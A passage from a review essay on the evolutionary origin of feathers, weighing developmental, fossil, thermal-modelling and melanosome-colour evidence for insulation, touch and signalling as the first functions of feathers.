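The ages of the genes don't settle the order either. Benton and colleagues date the genes that lay out placodes to the common ancestor of all vertebrates, about 520 million years ago. They estimate that about 86% of the DNA elements that regulate feather genes were in place by the origin of the archosaurs, the group that contains crocodiles, pterosaurs and dinosaurs, more than 250 million years ago. Most of these genes and regulatory elements are therefore at least as old as the earliest proposed date for feathers. They also link the evolution of feathers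 in theropods to a burst of gene copying that produced more than 150 genes for feather proteins. This changed what feathers were made of, but it doesn't show the order in which the barbs, shaft and vane evolved.

### How well the fossils fit

The order of feather types among fossil theropods, from single strands to unequal vanes, agrees with Prum's scheme. Prum could not have fitted the scheme to *Dilong* or *Sciurumimus*, because palaeontologists described them only in 2004 and 2012.

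But the fossils are a weaker test than this suggests, because the classical theory also puts the closed vane late. The two theories disagree about whether tufts without a shaft came before the shaft, and the fossils help little with that question. Xu and Barrett put the radiating tufts of *Sinosauropteryx* and the side-branching strands of *Dilong* in the same stage. Prum and Brush cite *Sinosauropteryx* as an example of both the unbranched tube and the tuft. The fossils have not settled the order of rachis and barbules for all feathers either, though Dhouailly, in *Evo Devo of the Vertebrates Integument*, thinks the rachis sometimes came first.

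Researchers can also build the growth order into the statistical models they use to infer ancestors' traits. Cockx, Benton and Keating (2025), in *Estimating Ancestral States of Complex Characters*, did this with data on 94 dinosaurs and pterosaurs. In one type of model, a lineage cannot gain two dependent parts at once, so a scaly animal has to evolve simple feathers before vaned ones. Across all their models, the results broadly favoured separate origins for the filaments of pterosaurs and dinosaurs, and a later date for feathers than earlier studies had suggested. Benton had argued for the early date in 2019.

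Even if growth fixes the order of steps within a lineage, several lineages could have taken the same steps separately. There is also a risk of circular reasoning, because the results of a model that excludes skipped steps are not evidence that evolution never skipped one.

### Feathers that no living bird grows

Living birds have feathers that match every stage in Prum's scheme, so it requires no imaginary structures. Prum and Brush accept that the simple feathers among these are later simplifications of complex ones. For example, Foth notes that the feathers of flightless birds have fewer barbs and reduced barbules, which makes them more like down or bristles. A simple feather on a fossil could also be a late simplification, as the broad strands of *Yutyrannus* may be.

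Fossils also include forms of feather that living birds do not grow. Cockx and colleagues count at least 13 forms on dinosaurs other than birds. The clearest example of an extinct form comes from early birds. *Mid-Cretaceous amber inclusions reveal morphogenesis of extinct rachis-dominated feathers* describes pieces of feather with a very thin shaft, grooved along the top and hollow underneath. The shaft has no obvious trace of the spongy pith that fills a modern rachis. The pieces are short and probably come from near the feathers' tips, so the shaft may have been different lower down.

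Young animals did not always grow their feathers in the usual modern order either. Most living birds begin with down and grow vaned feathers later. Xu and Barrett describe a hatchling enantiornithine, a member of an extinct group of early birds, whose first feathers seem to have been closer to contour feathers than to down. Some living birds are similar, so this specimen alone proves little, but Xu and Barrett conclude from a wider set of fossils that early feather growth was probably more flexible than it is today. Living birds may therefore preserve only some of the ways a feather can form, though this does not overturn Prum's order.

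### When did the follicle appear?

Prum proposed in 1999 that feathers began with the first follicle, but living birds show that barbs can start forming without one. Foth reports that the follicle forms before the barb ridges in the ostrich, but after them in the mallard, greylag goose, pigeon and rockhopper penguin. In the chicken it can form before, after or at the same time. Benton and colleagues describe 1975 experiments in which Dhouailly combined skin layers from lizard, chick and mouse embryos. The chick tissue formed disorganised barb ridges with no follicle around them.

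Foth still thinks the key innovation was probably a follicle with a ring-shaped collar inside it. Xu and Barrett think the follicle may have arisen after the first filaments. If it did, the first animals with filaments may have been unable to raise them, because in living birds the muscles that move a feather attach to the outside of its follicle.

The tube may also not have come first, because the strands of *Kulindadromeus* appear to have been solid. Dhouailly thinks that single barbs like these later evolved into branched feathers. If so, barbs are older than the tube, which in Prum's scheme divides to form them. This objection depends on one animal, whose strands may not be feathers.

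### Scales beside feathers

Prum's scheme describes how a single feather changed, so it does not predict what covered the rest of the body. Growth in living birds is a misleading guide to that. Benton and colleagues report that a chick's leg scales, which form where the embryo suppresses feathers, are closer in molecular profile to chick feathers than to alligator scales. This evidence alone might suggest that the scales of feathered dinosaurs were altered feathers.

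The reptile-type scales of *Psittacosaurus* suggest otherwise. Yang and colleagues think this older type of skin still protected the animal from abrasion, drying and infection wherever it had no bristles. *Juravenator*, a small theropod, also had both scales and filaments.

Yang and colleagues suggest that genes that mark out regions of the body could have kept the two kinds of skin separate. In pigeons, genes of this kind affect whether the feet grow scales or feathers. Normally, *Pitx1* is active in the developing leg, *Tbx5* is not, and the feet are scaly. In pigeons with feathered feet, *Tbx5* is active in the leg and *Pitx1* is less active than usual.

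Modern bird skin also seems to have evolved in stages. *Fossilized skin reveals coevolution with feathers and metabolism in feathered dinosaurs* examines three dinosaurs closely related to birds and one early bird. It concludes that feathered skin had gained many but not all of its modern features by the Middle Jurassic.

### Growth does not show what a feather was for

*Development and evolutionary origin of feathers* calls its model "functionally neutral". Growth shows which feather forms are easy to reach from others. According to Foth, nearly all feather shapes come from changes to a few features of growth, such as the number of barb ridges, their width and angle, and the rate at which new ones appear. A small change in one of these can produce a very different feather, but the change is the same whether the new feather helps keep a bird warm or attract a mate.

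A feather's form can rule out some functions, such as flight for a tuft without a vane, but most stages allow several. Among living feathers, only bristles and filoplumes have nerves at their base, and both sense touch. A single strand might have begun as a feeler, as insulation or as ornament.

Prum and Brush suggest that each new part may have had a different first function. They are confident only that the first tube to grow out of the skin gave the animal some advantage. Even that is an assumption, because a new trait can also spread by chance or as a side effect of another trait that selection favours.

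## Did the first feathers keep animals warm?

The most common answer to what the first feathers were for is warmth. Benton and colleagues presume that they evolved as insulation in the small, warm-blooded ancestors of dinosaurs and pterosaurs. That answer combines three claims with unequal support:

- Early feathers could insulate. The evidence is strong for a dense coat, but a few scattered strands would have done little and might even have cooled the animal.
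- Early feathers did insulate. This is likely for small theropods with dense coats. It is unknown for the animals that had the very first feathers, because nobody has found their skin.
- Natural selection for warmth produced feathers. This is plausible but weakly supported, since feathers that arose for touch or display could later have thickened into the same coat.

### How a coat holds heat

Still air conducts heat poorly, so a coat of filaments slows heat loss by trapping a layer of air against the skin. Body heat must cross this layer before wind can carry it away. Some heat still escapes by conduction through the air and filaments and by infrared radiation. Terrill and Shultz describe how birds raise their feathers to thicken the layer in the cold, and move them aside to expose bare patches of skin and lose heat. Chicks that hatch naked cannot keep a steady body temperature until their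 feathers grow.

A coat slows heat loss but does not produce heat. Leaving aside sunshine and evaporation, the difference between a resting animal's temperature and the air's equals its heat production multiplied by the resistance of its skin and coat to heat flow. An animal that produces almost no heat stays close to air temperature whatever its coat. Lovelace, Hartman and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Dragons*, estimate that a 21-kilogram theropod would produce 3.4 watts at rest with a lizard's metabolism and 22.2 watts with a ratite's. The same coat would therefore keep it about 6.5 times further above air temperature with a ratite's metabolism. A coat could help a basking animal stay warm into the evening, but it would also slow the animal's warming the next morning.

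Small animals gain most from insulation because animals produce heat throughout their volume but lose it through their surface. An animal twice as long, wide and tall as another has four times the surface but eight times the volume. *The macroecology of Mesozoic dinosaurs* describes the first dinosaurs as small and bipedal, and Benton and colleagues argue that species less than two metres long could not have relied on their bulk to stay warm.

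### Did the ancestors of birds produce enough heat?

Benton and colleagues cite several kinds of evidence that animals on the line to dinosaurs had a fast metabolism by the Early Triassic. Fossil trackways show a change from sprawling to upright legs about 252 million years ago, and an upright animal can breathe while it runs. The small canals and cell spaces in Triassic archosaur bones indicate small red blood cells, which are associated with a high capacity for exercise. The bones also grew quickly, more like a bird's than a crocodile's. Dinosaurs and pterosaurs had hollows in their skeletons for air sacs, which help living birds draw air through their lungs in one direction.

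Isotopes in teeth and eggshells give rough body temperatures for later animals, because the mix of heavy and light isotopes depends partly on the temperature at which the tooth or shell formed. Lovelace and colleagues cite estimates of 36 to 38 °C for the sauropod lineage and about 32 ± 3 °C for an oviraptorosaur that laid eggs more than 45 degrees from the equator. Some researchers also see the wider variety of pigment bodies in Pennaraptora as a sign of changing physiology, but that variety appeared long after the first filaments.

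This evidence suggests that a coat would have been useful to early dinosaurs, but it does not show that they had one. Much of it applies to archosaurs in general, including the line that led to crocodiles. Lovelace and colleagues allow that this line may also have had a raised metabolism, yet no fossil from it has filaments. If its metabolism was raised, then some lineages had a raised metabolism without a coat.

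### Coats on fossils

The most direct evidence that early feathers kept animals warm is the position and density of the filaments. Cincotta and colleagues note that pterosaur filaments were densely packed and spread over the body, as insulation should be, and that small theropods with simple feathers fit the same explanation. A dense coat on a small animal that produced its own heat would have slowed heat loss even if it also served another purpose. The covering of *Sinosauropteryx* and its relatives therefore probably insulated them.

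But the same covering suits camouflage, which has to hide the whole animal. Xu and Barrett list insulation, camouflage and display as the likeliest roles for the single strands of early tetanurans, and add that one strand could have served all three. They also suggest that the tail crest of *Sciurumimus*, which would have held little of the body's heat, may point to an early role in signalling.

*A gigantic feathered dinosaur from the Lower Cretaceous of China* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2012) describes three skeletons of *Yutyrannus*, the largest dinosaur in this debate. The biggest animal weighed an estimated 1,414 kilograms, about 40 times as much as the largest dinosaur previously found with preserved feathers. The filaments were at least 15 centimetres long on the tail and more than 20 on the neck. Feathers on such a large animal were a surprise because large mammals in warm places tend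 to lose their hair. But *Yutyrannus* lived in a cool region, with a mean annual temperature of about 10 °C, compared with about 18 °C at a similar latitude in the Late Cretaceous. Xu, Wang and colleagues suggest that its long feathers may have been an adaptation to the cold.

An animal that large needed insulation less than a small one did, so its feathers could also be evidence for display. Only patches of plumage survive, and Xu, Wang and colleagues could not rule out that the feathers covered just part of the body and served mainly as ornaments. The tail filaments lie too close together to tell whether they are the broad kind that Xu and Barrett regard as ornamental. *Yutyrannus* also lived at least 50 million years after the latest proposed date for the first feathers, so it can show that a giant dinosaur kept its feathers but not why feathers first evolved.

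The sample also favours cool climates, because most fossils with preserved filaments come from north-eastern China. *Orogeny and topography influenced Jurassic–Cretaceous terrestrial ecosystem evolution in northeastern Asia* reports that rising mountains had already cooled the region in the Middle and Late Jurassic. If feathers were mainly for warmth, related animals in hot places should have had thinner coats, but nobody yet has an equally well-preserved set of fossils from a hot region to compare.

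### Would a Triassic theropod have needed a coat?

*Coelophysis* was a slender Late Triassic theropod with no preserved skin. Lovelace and colleagues tested whether it could have lived without a coat, using Niche Mapper, a program that works out an animal's heat budget hour by hour. The program balances this equation:

*M* − *E* − *S* = *F* = *R* + *C* − *G*

Here *M* is the heat the animal produces, *E* the heat it loses by breathing and evaporation, and *S* the heat it stores. The remaining heat, *F*, flows out through the coat. It equals the heat the surface loses by radiation (*R*) and by convection to moving air (*C*), minus the heat it gains from the sun (*G*). If the equation doesn't balance at the expected metabolic rate, the simulated animal raises its filaments, changes the blood flow to its skin, lets its temperature drift, or pants. It can also move into shade or out of the wind.

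The team simulated an adult of 21 kilograms on one day in each month. They combined three climates (air temperatures of 16–30, 20–34 and 26–40 °C) with three metabolic rates and three ranges of body temperature, giving 27 combinations for each type of coat. The metabolic rates, from slowest to fastest, were those of a lizard, a monotreme (the group that includes the platypus) and a ratite. A full coat had 2,000 filaments per square centimetre, each 30 millimetres long, lying in a layer 10 millimetres deep. The table gives the results and the air temperatures at which an animal with a ratite's metabolism and steady body temperature was comfortable.

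| Coat | Viable combinations out of 27 | Comfortable air temperature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 30–36 °C |
| Upper half of the body | 6 | A range up to 3 °C wider than with no coat |
| Whole body | 10 | 12–30 °C |

The counts are approximate, because several other combinations were borderline. The bare animal was too cold in the cold climate at every metabolic rate. With a ratite's metabolism and steady body temperature, it would have needed more than twice its normal food there. But a fully coated animal with the fastest metabolism overheated in the hot climate. Large size could make up for the lack of a coat, since a bare *Plateosaurus*, an 850-kilogram plant-eating dinosaur, was viable in 10 combinations, as many as the fully coated *Coelophysis*.

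The case for a coat also depends on where the animals lived. *Coelophysis bauri* lived in hot lowlands near the equator, in what is now the south-western United States. A relative of similar size, *C. rhodesiensis*, lived in southern Africa, where winters were cold. *Global latitudinal gradients and the evolution of body size in dinosaurs* gives modelled mean annual temperatures for the Triassic of about 30 °C at the equator and 3 to 10 °C at middle to high latitudes, though the modelled temperatures at high latitudes are lower than the geological evidence indicates. No single combination of metabolism and body temperature suited *Coelophysis* in both the hot and the cold climate. Lovelace and colleagues found that changing the coat made both climates suitable, and concluded that most small relatives of dinosaurs and pterosaurs probably needed insulation as their metabolism rose.

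*Coelophysis* lived before the Early Jurassic and was not a tetanuran, so under the late hypothesis it should have had no true feathers. If it needed an insulating coat, either feathers are older than that hypothesis implies or its lineage evolved a covering separately.

But whether an animal needed insulation depends on what other ways it had of coping with cold. The team ruled out burrowing and hibernation as unlikely for an adult *Coelophysis*. They think small animals with no known coat that lived in cool regions at about the same time, such as the early turtle *Proganochelys* and the slender crocodile relative *Terrestrisuchus*, almost certainly survived by burrowing or becoming dormant. In preliminary runs, young *Plateosaurus* of 10 and 20 kilograms coped with the middle climate by sheltering alone. In the model, *Coelophysis* can also raise its filaments, which may not have been possible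 before the follicle evolved.

The simulations show that a full coat would have helped a small theropod in a cool place. But the simulated animal starts with a dense coat, so the results don't explain how such a coat could have begun.

### The problem of the first few strands

Selection can build up a trait only if each stage is useful, and a thin scatter of filaments doesn't trap air to keep an animal warm. Myhrvold, Stone and Bou-Zeid (2012), in *What Is the Use of Elephant Hair?*, calculated that sparse hairs cool an animal. Each hair conducts heat away from the skin and into faster-moving air, like a metal fin on an engine. On an elephant's smoother skin, 1,500 hairs per square metre raised heat loss by up to 23% in light wind, compared with up to 16% on rough skin. The table gives the published densities per square metre.

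| Strands per square centimetre | What the figure refers to |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | About the densest hair on an elephant |
| 30 | Approximate point at which hair changes from cooling to insulating |
| 200 | A human scalp |
| 800–1,000 | Minimum for a large reduction in heat loss, according to Lovelace and colleagues |
| 2,000 | The coat in the *Coelophysis* simulations |

A lineage that started with bare skin and slowly added strands would have lost slightly more heat at first, then gained very little insulation until the coat was many times denser. It is hard to explain those early stages by selection for warmth.

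One reply is that the cooling effect was small. A long strand carries away heat equal to (π/2) × √(*hkd*³) times the temperature difference between skin and air, where *d* is the strand's diameter, *k* its conductivity and *h* the rate at which its surface passes heat to the air. Myhrvold and colleagues used a diameter of half a millimetre. The strands of *Kulindadromeus*, the Siberian ornithischian, were about a fifth as thick, so each would have carried away about a tenth as much heat. A small animal would therefore have lost little heat through thin strands, but they still would not have kept it warm.

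On the Dinosaur Mailing List, Orenstein (2015) asked whether even sparse bristles might hold a layer of air near the skin. The elephant study is evidence against this at very low densities, where hair barely changes the airflow. Bristles somewhat denser than the break-even point might have held such a layer, but nobody in the exchange calculated how large the effect would be.

A better reply is that the first strands need not have been sparse. Benton and colleagues note that vertebrate skin generally has dense arrays of outgrowths. If a filament replaced every scale, and the scales were a millimetre across, the animal would have had about 100 strands per square centimetre from the start. That is above the break-even point, though well below the density needed for a large effect. A coat could also have spread from a dense patch. In the *Coelophysis* simulations, covering only the upper half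 of the body doubled the number of viable combinations. But no fossil is close enough to the origin of feathers to show whether they began as a dense patch, sparse strands or a full coat.

Myhrvold and colleagues build on this objection, suggesting that hair may first have evolved to shed heat. *Re: Bristles before down*, a message to the same mailing list, extends the idea to feathers, which would have cooled archosaurs in hot places and insulated their descendants once the strands grew denser. The idea is more plausible for a large animal with too much heat than for a small one that struggled to keep warm, and no fossils support it yet.

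### Touch, shade and display

Persons and Currie (2015) propose in *Bristles before down* that simple feathers began as touch-sensitive bristles on the face. This avoids the problem that sparse feathers hold in little heat, because even a single bristle can work as a feeler. Where the bristles grew densely enough, they happened to warm part of the head, and selection for warmth then spread them over the body as a coat. In this account, insulation explains the coat but not the first feathers. Researchers have proposed a similar origin for mammal hair, and naked mole-rats still have a few whisker-like hairs that they use for touch.

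Living birds show that the proposed first stage works. *Anatomy of avian rictal bristles in Caprimulgiformes reveals reduced tactile function* describes the bristles around the beak as the simplest feathers in external structure and likens them to whiskers. According to *The Development of Facial Bristles in Tawny Frogmouths*, a survey of 1,022 species found that birds that feed in dim light were more likely to have long bristles, although experiments have not always shown that birds use them to find food. These bristles probably evolved from more complex feathers by becoming simpler, so their function today does not establish what the first feathers did.

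The fossils provide little direct evidence for the bristle hypothesis. *Kulindadromeus* and some pterosaurs had filaments on the head, but those of *Sciurumimus* were on the tail. No fossil shows whether the base of an early filament had nerves.

According to the heat-shield hypothesis, early feathers protected the body from solar radiation. Terrill and Shultz trace the idea to Regal, who proposed in 1975 that feathers began as scales that lengthened to shade the skin. Emus show that plumage can protect against the sun, since they stay in the open during the hottest part of the day while kangaroos have to find shade. But *Efficacy and Function of Feathers, Hair, and Glabrous Skin* reports that in herbivores a thicker coat often lets more heat reach the skin.

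Regal's hypothesis also has a weak starting point, because feathers probably did not evolve from lengthened scales. It could be revised to start with filaments, but sparse, thin filaments cast little shade, just as they provide little insulation. In the *Coelophysis* simulations, a full coat lowered the highest comfortable temperature from 36 to 30 °C, but those runs did not include sunshine, so they do not test shading.

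Warming eggs is a form of insulation, but the best evidence for it concerns the vaned arm feathers of later dinosaurs. Display and camouflage don't need a dense coat, at least not over the whole body, and could have been useful from the start. Persons and Currie were sceptical of display, which they called "something of a default explanation" for any structure with no other obvious use, and wrote that nothing particular to the form of simple feathers supports it. Two years later they softened this view in *A continued role for signalling functions in the early evolution of feathers* (2017), written with Graeme Ruxton. The three argued that touch and signalling would have worked together more naturally than touch and warmth, so bristles may have become signals before, or instead of, becoming a coat.

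## Did early feathers serve as signals?

Even a few thin strands, too sparse to keep an animal warm, could have worked as a signal. In biology, a signal is a feature that evolved because of how other animals respond to it. Most of the fossil evidence for signalling by feathers comes from colour, which palaeontologists infer from melanosomes, microscopic pigment bodies that survive in some fossil feathers. Palaeontologists can often tell dark plumage from light, and sometimes black from brown, but they have much more difficulty working out whether a pattern attracted mates, threatened rivals or hid the animal from predators.

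### How melanosomes indicate colour

Animals make two main kinds of melanin: eumelanin, which gives black and dark brown, and phaeomelanin, which gives pale yellow to reddish brown. In the feathers of living birds, melanosomes rich in eumelanin are usually long and narrow, while those rich in phaeomelanin are short and rounded. Zhang, Kearns and colleagues (2010), in *Fossilized melanosomes and the colour of Cretaceous dinosaurs and birds*, found both shapes in the Liaoning fossils. The long ones were about 800 to 1,000 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) long and 200 to 400 wide, and most of the rounded ones were 500 to 700 long and 300 to 600 wide. The keratin of a buried feather usually decays, but melanin is tough, so melanosomes can survive as solid bodies or leave hollow moulds.

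Li, Gao and colleagues (2010), in *Plumage Color Patterns of an Extinct Dinosaur*, used these shapes to work out the colours of *Anchiornis*, the small Jurassic animal with symmetrical wing feathers:

1. They took 29 tiny samples from every preserved feather type and body region.
2. They photographed the samples with an electron microscope and measured the melanosomes.
3. They measured melanosomes in black, grey and brown feathers from living birds, and found the combination of measurements that best separated the three colours. The measurements were the variation in length, the skew in width, the ratio of length to width, and the density.
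4. They applied the same formula to the fossil samples to get the probability of each colour.
5. They interpreted samples with few or no melanosomes as white.

The formula assigned a colour to 24 samples with a probability above 0.9. A few others were ambiguous, with probabilities between 0.56 and 0.74. These probabilities hold only if melanosome shape and colour were related in *Anchiornis* as they are in living birds, and if fossilisation did not change the melanosomes much.

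### Where the inference can fail

The bodies may instead be bacteria that fed on the decaying feathers, since such bacteria can have the same size and shape as melanosomes. Zhang and colleagues argued against this because the bodies lay inside the feather's remains, whereas a film of bacteria would have coated its surface. Chemistry provides a better test. Lindgren, Sjövall and colleagues (2015), in *Molecular composition and ultrastructure of Jurassic paravian feathers*, fired ions at a head feather from a second *Anchiornis* and identified the fragments that came off. The fragments matched animal eumelanin more closely than bacterial melanins and included no trace of bacterial cell walls. But some hollow imprints in the surrounding clay were jumbled, varied in shape and had no melanin signal, and the team could not rule out that microbes had made them.

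*Hierarchical biota-level and taxonomic controls on the chemistry of fossil melanosomes* (2020) calls the bacterial explanation "untenable" for fossil melanosomes in general, because chemical evidence of melanin is abundant and bacteria rarely survive as organic remains outside amber or chert. That answers the general objection, but a hollow mould without melanin can still be misidentified.

Heat and decay can also alter the evidence. In *Taphonomic experiments reveal authentic molecular signals for fossil melanins* (2023), Slater, Ito and colleagues heated feathers from living birds for an hour. At 250 °C, black feathers lost 52% of the chemical markers of melanin and rufous feathers lost 69%. White egret feathers, which contain almost no melanin, ended up with about five times their original level of markers, probably because their proteins had broken down into the same chemicals. A faint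 chemical signal is therefore weak evidence of pigment. The team still found good evidence of phaeomelanin in the dromaeosaur *Sinornithosaurus* and the early bird *Confuciusornis*, so chemistry can sometimes confirm a reddish colour. They report that reconstructions from melanosome shape alone are only 61.9% accurate.

Melanin is also only one source of colour, and carotenoids, which make many birds yellow or bright red, leave no melanosomes. Jakob Vinther, one of the *Anchiornis* team, said in National Geographic's *The renaissance of technicolour dinosaurs continues and the gloves come off* that carotenoids can leave chemical traces, but that the team had studied shape, not chemistry. Iridescence depends on both the shape and the arrangement of melanosomes. *Iridescent structural coloration in a crested Cretaceous enantiornithine bird* (2025) describes a crest that the usual method would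 have classed as black or nearly iridescent, but that thin sections and a three-dimensional model showed was iridescent all over.

The most serious problem for early feathers is that melanosome shape may not indicate their colour. *Melanosome evolution indicates a key physiological shift within feathered dinosaurs* (2014) compared melanosomes from 181 living species and 13 fossils. Shape and colour were linked in mammals and in maniraptorans, a group slightly larger than Pennaraptora that includes birds. They were not linked in the skin of living lizards, turtles and crocodiles. Melanosomes in the simple filaments of other dinosaurs and of pterosaurs had the same narrow range of shapes as those in that skin.

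Pinheiro, Prado and colleagues (2019), in *Chemical characterization of pterosaur melanin challenges color inferences in extinct animals*, found a mismatch between the shape and chemistry of melanosomes in the head crest of the pterosaur *Tupandactylus*. The melanosomes averaged 653 by 441 nanometres, dimensions that would suggest reddish brown in a bird. But chemical breakdown of the melanin yielded markers of eumelanin and none of phaeomelanin. They warn that researchers inferred the colours of *Sinosauropteryx* and *Anchiornis* from the shapes of melanosome moulds, without chemical support.

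Simple filaments are more reliable evidence of a pattern of light and dark than of any particular colour. Even inferring the pattern depends on knowing whether a pale patch had no pigment in life or lost its plumage after death.

### The banded tail of *Sinosauropteryx*

Zhang and colleagues sampled filaments near the base of a *Sinosauropteryx* tail, found only rounded melanosomes, and inferred that the tail's dark bands had been chestnut to rufous. They also used the melanosomes to answer critics who thought the filaments were frayed collagen. Birds make feather melanin mainly in the outer skin, while collagen lies in the layer below, so filaments with melanosomes embedded in them must have grown from the outer skin.

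The reddish colour is now in doubt, though this does not affect the bands. After the 2014 survey, a caption in Vergano (2014), *Feathered Dinosaur Colors Bloomed 150 Million Years Ago*, noted that the melanosomes could not show whether the animal was brown, blackish or grey.

Researchers have disagreed about what the tail bands were for. Benton, a co-author of the 2010 study, said in National Geographic's *What colours were dinosaur feathers?* that the tail indicated some kind of display, but that the team could not tell whether it was a warning or part of a contest for mates. In 2017, a team led by Vinther mapped the dark and light plumage over the whole body and interpreted it as camouflage. The animal had a dark back, a pale underside and a dark stripe across the eyes, as one team member explains in The Conversation's *We discovered this dinosaur had stripes*.

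Countershading, a dark back and pale belly, makes an animal harder to see. Light from above brightens the back and leaves the belly in shadow, which makes the body look solid. Countershading cancels out that effect, so the animal looks flatter. The best pattern depends on the habitat. Animals in the open usually have a sharp boundary between dark and light high on the body, while forest animals have a more gradual one lower down. Researchers put three-dimensional models of *Sinosauropteryx* in virtual habitats and found that its sharp, high boundary best matched the shadows that would form on its body in the open. The pattern would have helped it both hunt and avoid predators. One fossil has a lizard in its stomach, and early tyrannosauroids lived at the same time.

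This is better evidence than a resemblance to living animals, because the model predicts where the boundary should lie. But the test compares habitats on the assumption that the pattern was camouflage, so it does not test camouflage against other explanations, such as protection from sunlight, which melanin also provides. The bands on the tail have not been tested this way. The team suggests that they either broke up the tail's outline or drew a predator's attention away from the head. A distracting tail would have worked by being conspicuous, as it would in a display.

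Animals could be camouflaged without feathers. *Melanins in Fossil Animals* (2018) notes that *Psittacosaurus*, which was mostly scaly, and the armoured dinosaur *Borealopelta* seem to have been countershaded. Concealment may have affected the colour of early feathers, but it does not explain why an animal would need feathers.

### The plumage of *Anchiornis*

Li and colleagues reconstructed *Anchiornis* with a grey and black body, a rufous crown, rufous specks on the face, and long white limb feathers with black tips. The tips formed a dark edge along the forelimb and rows of dots above it. Li and colleagues concluded that selection for signalling may have been important early in the evolution of feathers. Vinther was more certain, telling The New York Times (2010) that the plumage "was definitely for showing off". According to the article, the black and white limbs might also have dazzled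 predators, as zebras' stripes may do.

The reconstruction is no better evidence for showing off to mates than for other uses. Li and colleagues note that some living owls use bold patterns in threat postures, and that redstarts and fantails flash them to startle insects into flight. The black tips may have protected the feathers from wear rather than served as a signal, since melanin makes the ends of gulls' wing feathers more durable.

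The second *Anchiornis* also casts doubt on the colours. Lindgren and colleagues found only long, narrow melanosomes in its head feathers, whereas Li and colleagues had found rounded ones in the first animal. The difference could be due to age, since the first animal was considerably smaller, or to sex, individual variation, or sampling different parts of a crest with several colours. The two animals may also be different species. Lindgren and colleagues note that the rounded moulds in the first animal lie in grains of sediment rather than in recognisable feather, so they may be displaced melanosomes or something else. The crest may be an artefact of the way the fossils were flattened.

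*Anchiornis* had complex, vaned feathers and lived at least 15 million years after the latest proposed date for the first feathers. Even if every detail of its reconstructed colours is right, they are evidence of what feathers could do by then, not of why feathers first evolved.

### The pigments of *Tupandactylus*

Pterosaurs may have inherited their filaments from a common ancestor with dinosaurs, though this is disputed. If they did, the filaments' colours might provide evidence about a much earlier stage of feather evolution. Previous studies of pterosaurs had found only uniform, oval melanosomes, which researchers had taken as a sign that early feathers varied little in colour and were mainly for warmth.

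Cincotta and colleagues measured 2,994 melanosomes in their *Tupandactylus* skull and found that the shapes differed between tissues. The last column of the table shows the average length divided by the average width.

| Tissue | Melanosomes measured | Average length × width (nanometres) | Length ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single strands | 406 | 848 × 255 | 3.3 |
| Branched structures | 878 | 794 × 303 | 2.6 |
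| Skin fibres between the crest and the back of the skull | 786 | 835 × 371 | 2.3 |
| Skin, rear of the crest | 693 | 702 × 344 | 2.0 |
| Skin, top of the crest | 231 | 649 × 400 | 1.6 |

A statistical test gave a probability of less than 1 in 10,000 that differences this large would arise by chance. But it counted each melanosome as independent evidence, although all of them came from 22 small samples of one animal. The widths also overlap a lot. The averages for the single strands and the branched structures differ by 48 nanometres, which is less than the standard deviation within either group.

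Cincotta and colleagues infer that the two kinds of filament probably had different colours, and that the ability to vary feather colour goes back to the ancestor of pterosaurs and dinosaurs. The first inference is plausible but uncertain, because Pinheiro and colleagues had shown that melanosome shape did not indicate the pigment in the crest of another *Tupandactylus*. The second depends on a family tree in which the filaments evolved only once. Cincotta and colleagues acknowledge that pterosaurs and theropods could instead have evolved varied melanosomes separately, or could have inherited the same genes and separately evolved this use for them.

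*Tupandactylus* probably used its head for display. Pinheiro and colleagues note that pterosaur crests grew faster than the rest of the body and, in some species, differed between the sexes. Coloured filaments at the edge of such a crest could easily have been part of the display. But its crest makes *Tupandactylus* a poor guide to a small, crestless ancestor that lived at least 100 million years earlier.

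### Filaments that look like ornaments

The form and position of filaments can also suggest display, even without evidence of colour. For example, Xu and Barrett suggest that the tail crest of *Sciurumimus* may have been an early signal. The only specimen is a juvenile, so it is unlikely to have used the crest for courtship at that age, but the crest could have served as a warning or as a signal to its own species.

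*Beipiaosaurus* is more informative because it had two kinds of feathers. According to Live Science's *Dinosaur Wore Primitive Down Coat*, short, slender, branched feathers covered most of its body, while long, broad, unbranched ones grew on its head, neck and trunk. The short feathers resemble the coats of other small theropods and probably kept the animal warm. The broad ones would have added little warmth. If they were ornaments, as Xu and Barrett think, *Beipiaosaurus* used different feathers for warmth and display at the same time. The evidence for display is still indirect and consists mainly of the lack of a better explanation.

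*A bony-crested Jurassic dinosaur with evidence of iridescent plumage* (2018) describes *Caihong*, a Late Jurassic member of Paraves with bony crests on its skull and feathers on its head, chest and tail that seem to have been iridescent. Bony ornaments are common in other dinosaurs but rare in early members of Paraves, and the paper suggests that feathers largely took over their role in signalling. If so, dinosaurs were already signalling with bony ornaments, and feathers gave them a new way to do it.

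### Why did melanosomes become more varied?

In the 2014 survey, the range of melanosome shapes widened abruptly near the origin of vaned feathers, at about the base of Pennaraptora. Researchers have linked the change to signalling, metabolism and new kinds of colour.

Richard Prum considers signalling the simplest explanation. In Vergano's article, he accepts the data but argues that colour alone could have driven rapid evolution once animals had long feathers and fur. A vane also has room for spots and bands, unlike a thin strand. Li and colleagues place the origin of patterns within single feathers at about the same point on the family tree, because the tail feathers of *Caudipteryx* had light and dark bands.

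Julia Clarke, a co-author of the 2014 survey, told Vergano that the story was more about physiology than colour. The hormone system that controls melanin also affects how animals use energy. The Jackson School of Geosciences' *New research revises conventions for deciphering color in dinosaurs* (2014) adds that many of the genes involved also influence food intake, the stress response and reproduction. Among living animals, only birds and mammals have this variety of melanosomes, and the two groups evolved high metabolic rates separately. But both groups also evolved coats, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of metabolism from the effect of feathers or fur. The bones and trackways that suggest a fast metabolism in the Early Triassic are about 80 million years older than the first vaned feathers. A later rise in metabolism is possible, but melanosomes alone are weak evidence for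 it.

The new kinds of colour may have arisen because feathers and fur hide the skin. Lizards get much of their colour from skin cells that reflect light or contain pigments other than melanin. A covered animal has to produce more of its colours with melanin, and long melanosomes allow darker and more iridescent shades. Pinheiro and colleagues point out a difficulty with this explanation, since pterosaurs also had a dense covering but, in the specimens then known, had few melanosome shapes.

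Xu and Barrett note that all three explanations could be true together. New colours are what changed, while signalling and metabolism are possible reasons for the change. The timing is also less certain than it looks, because the survey included only 13 fossils. The long melanosomes in *Tupandactylus* suggest that melanosome variety arose either earlier than the survey indicated or more than once.

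### From a pattern to a signal

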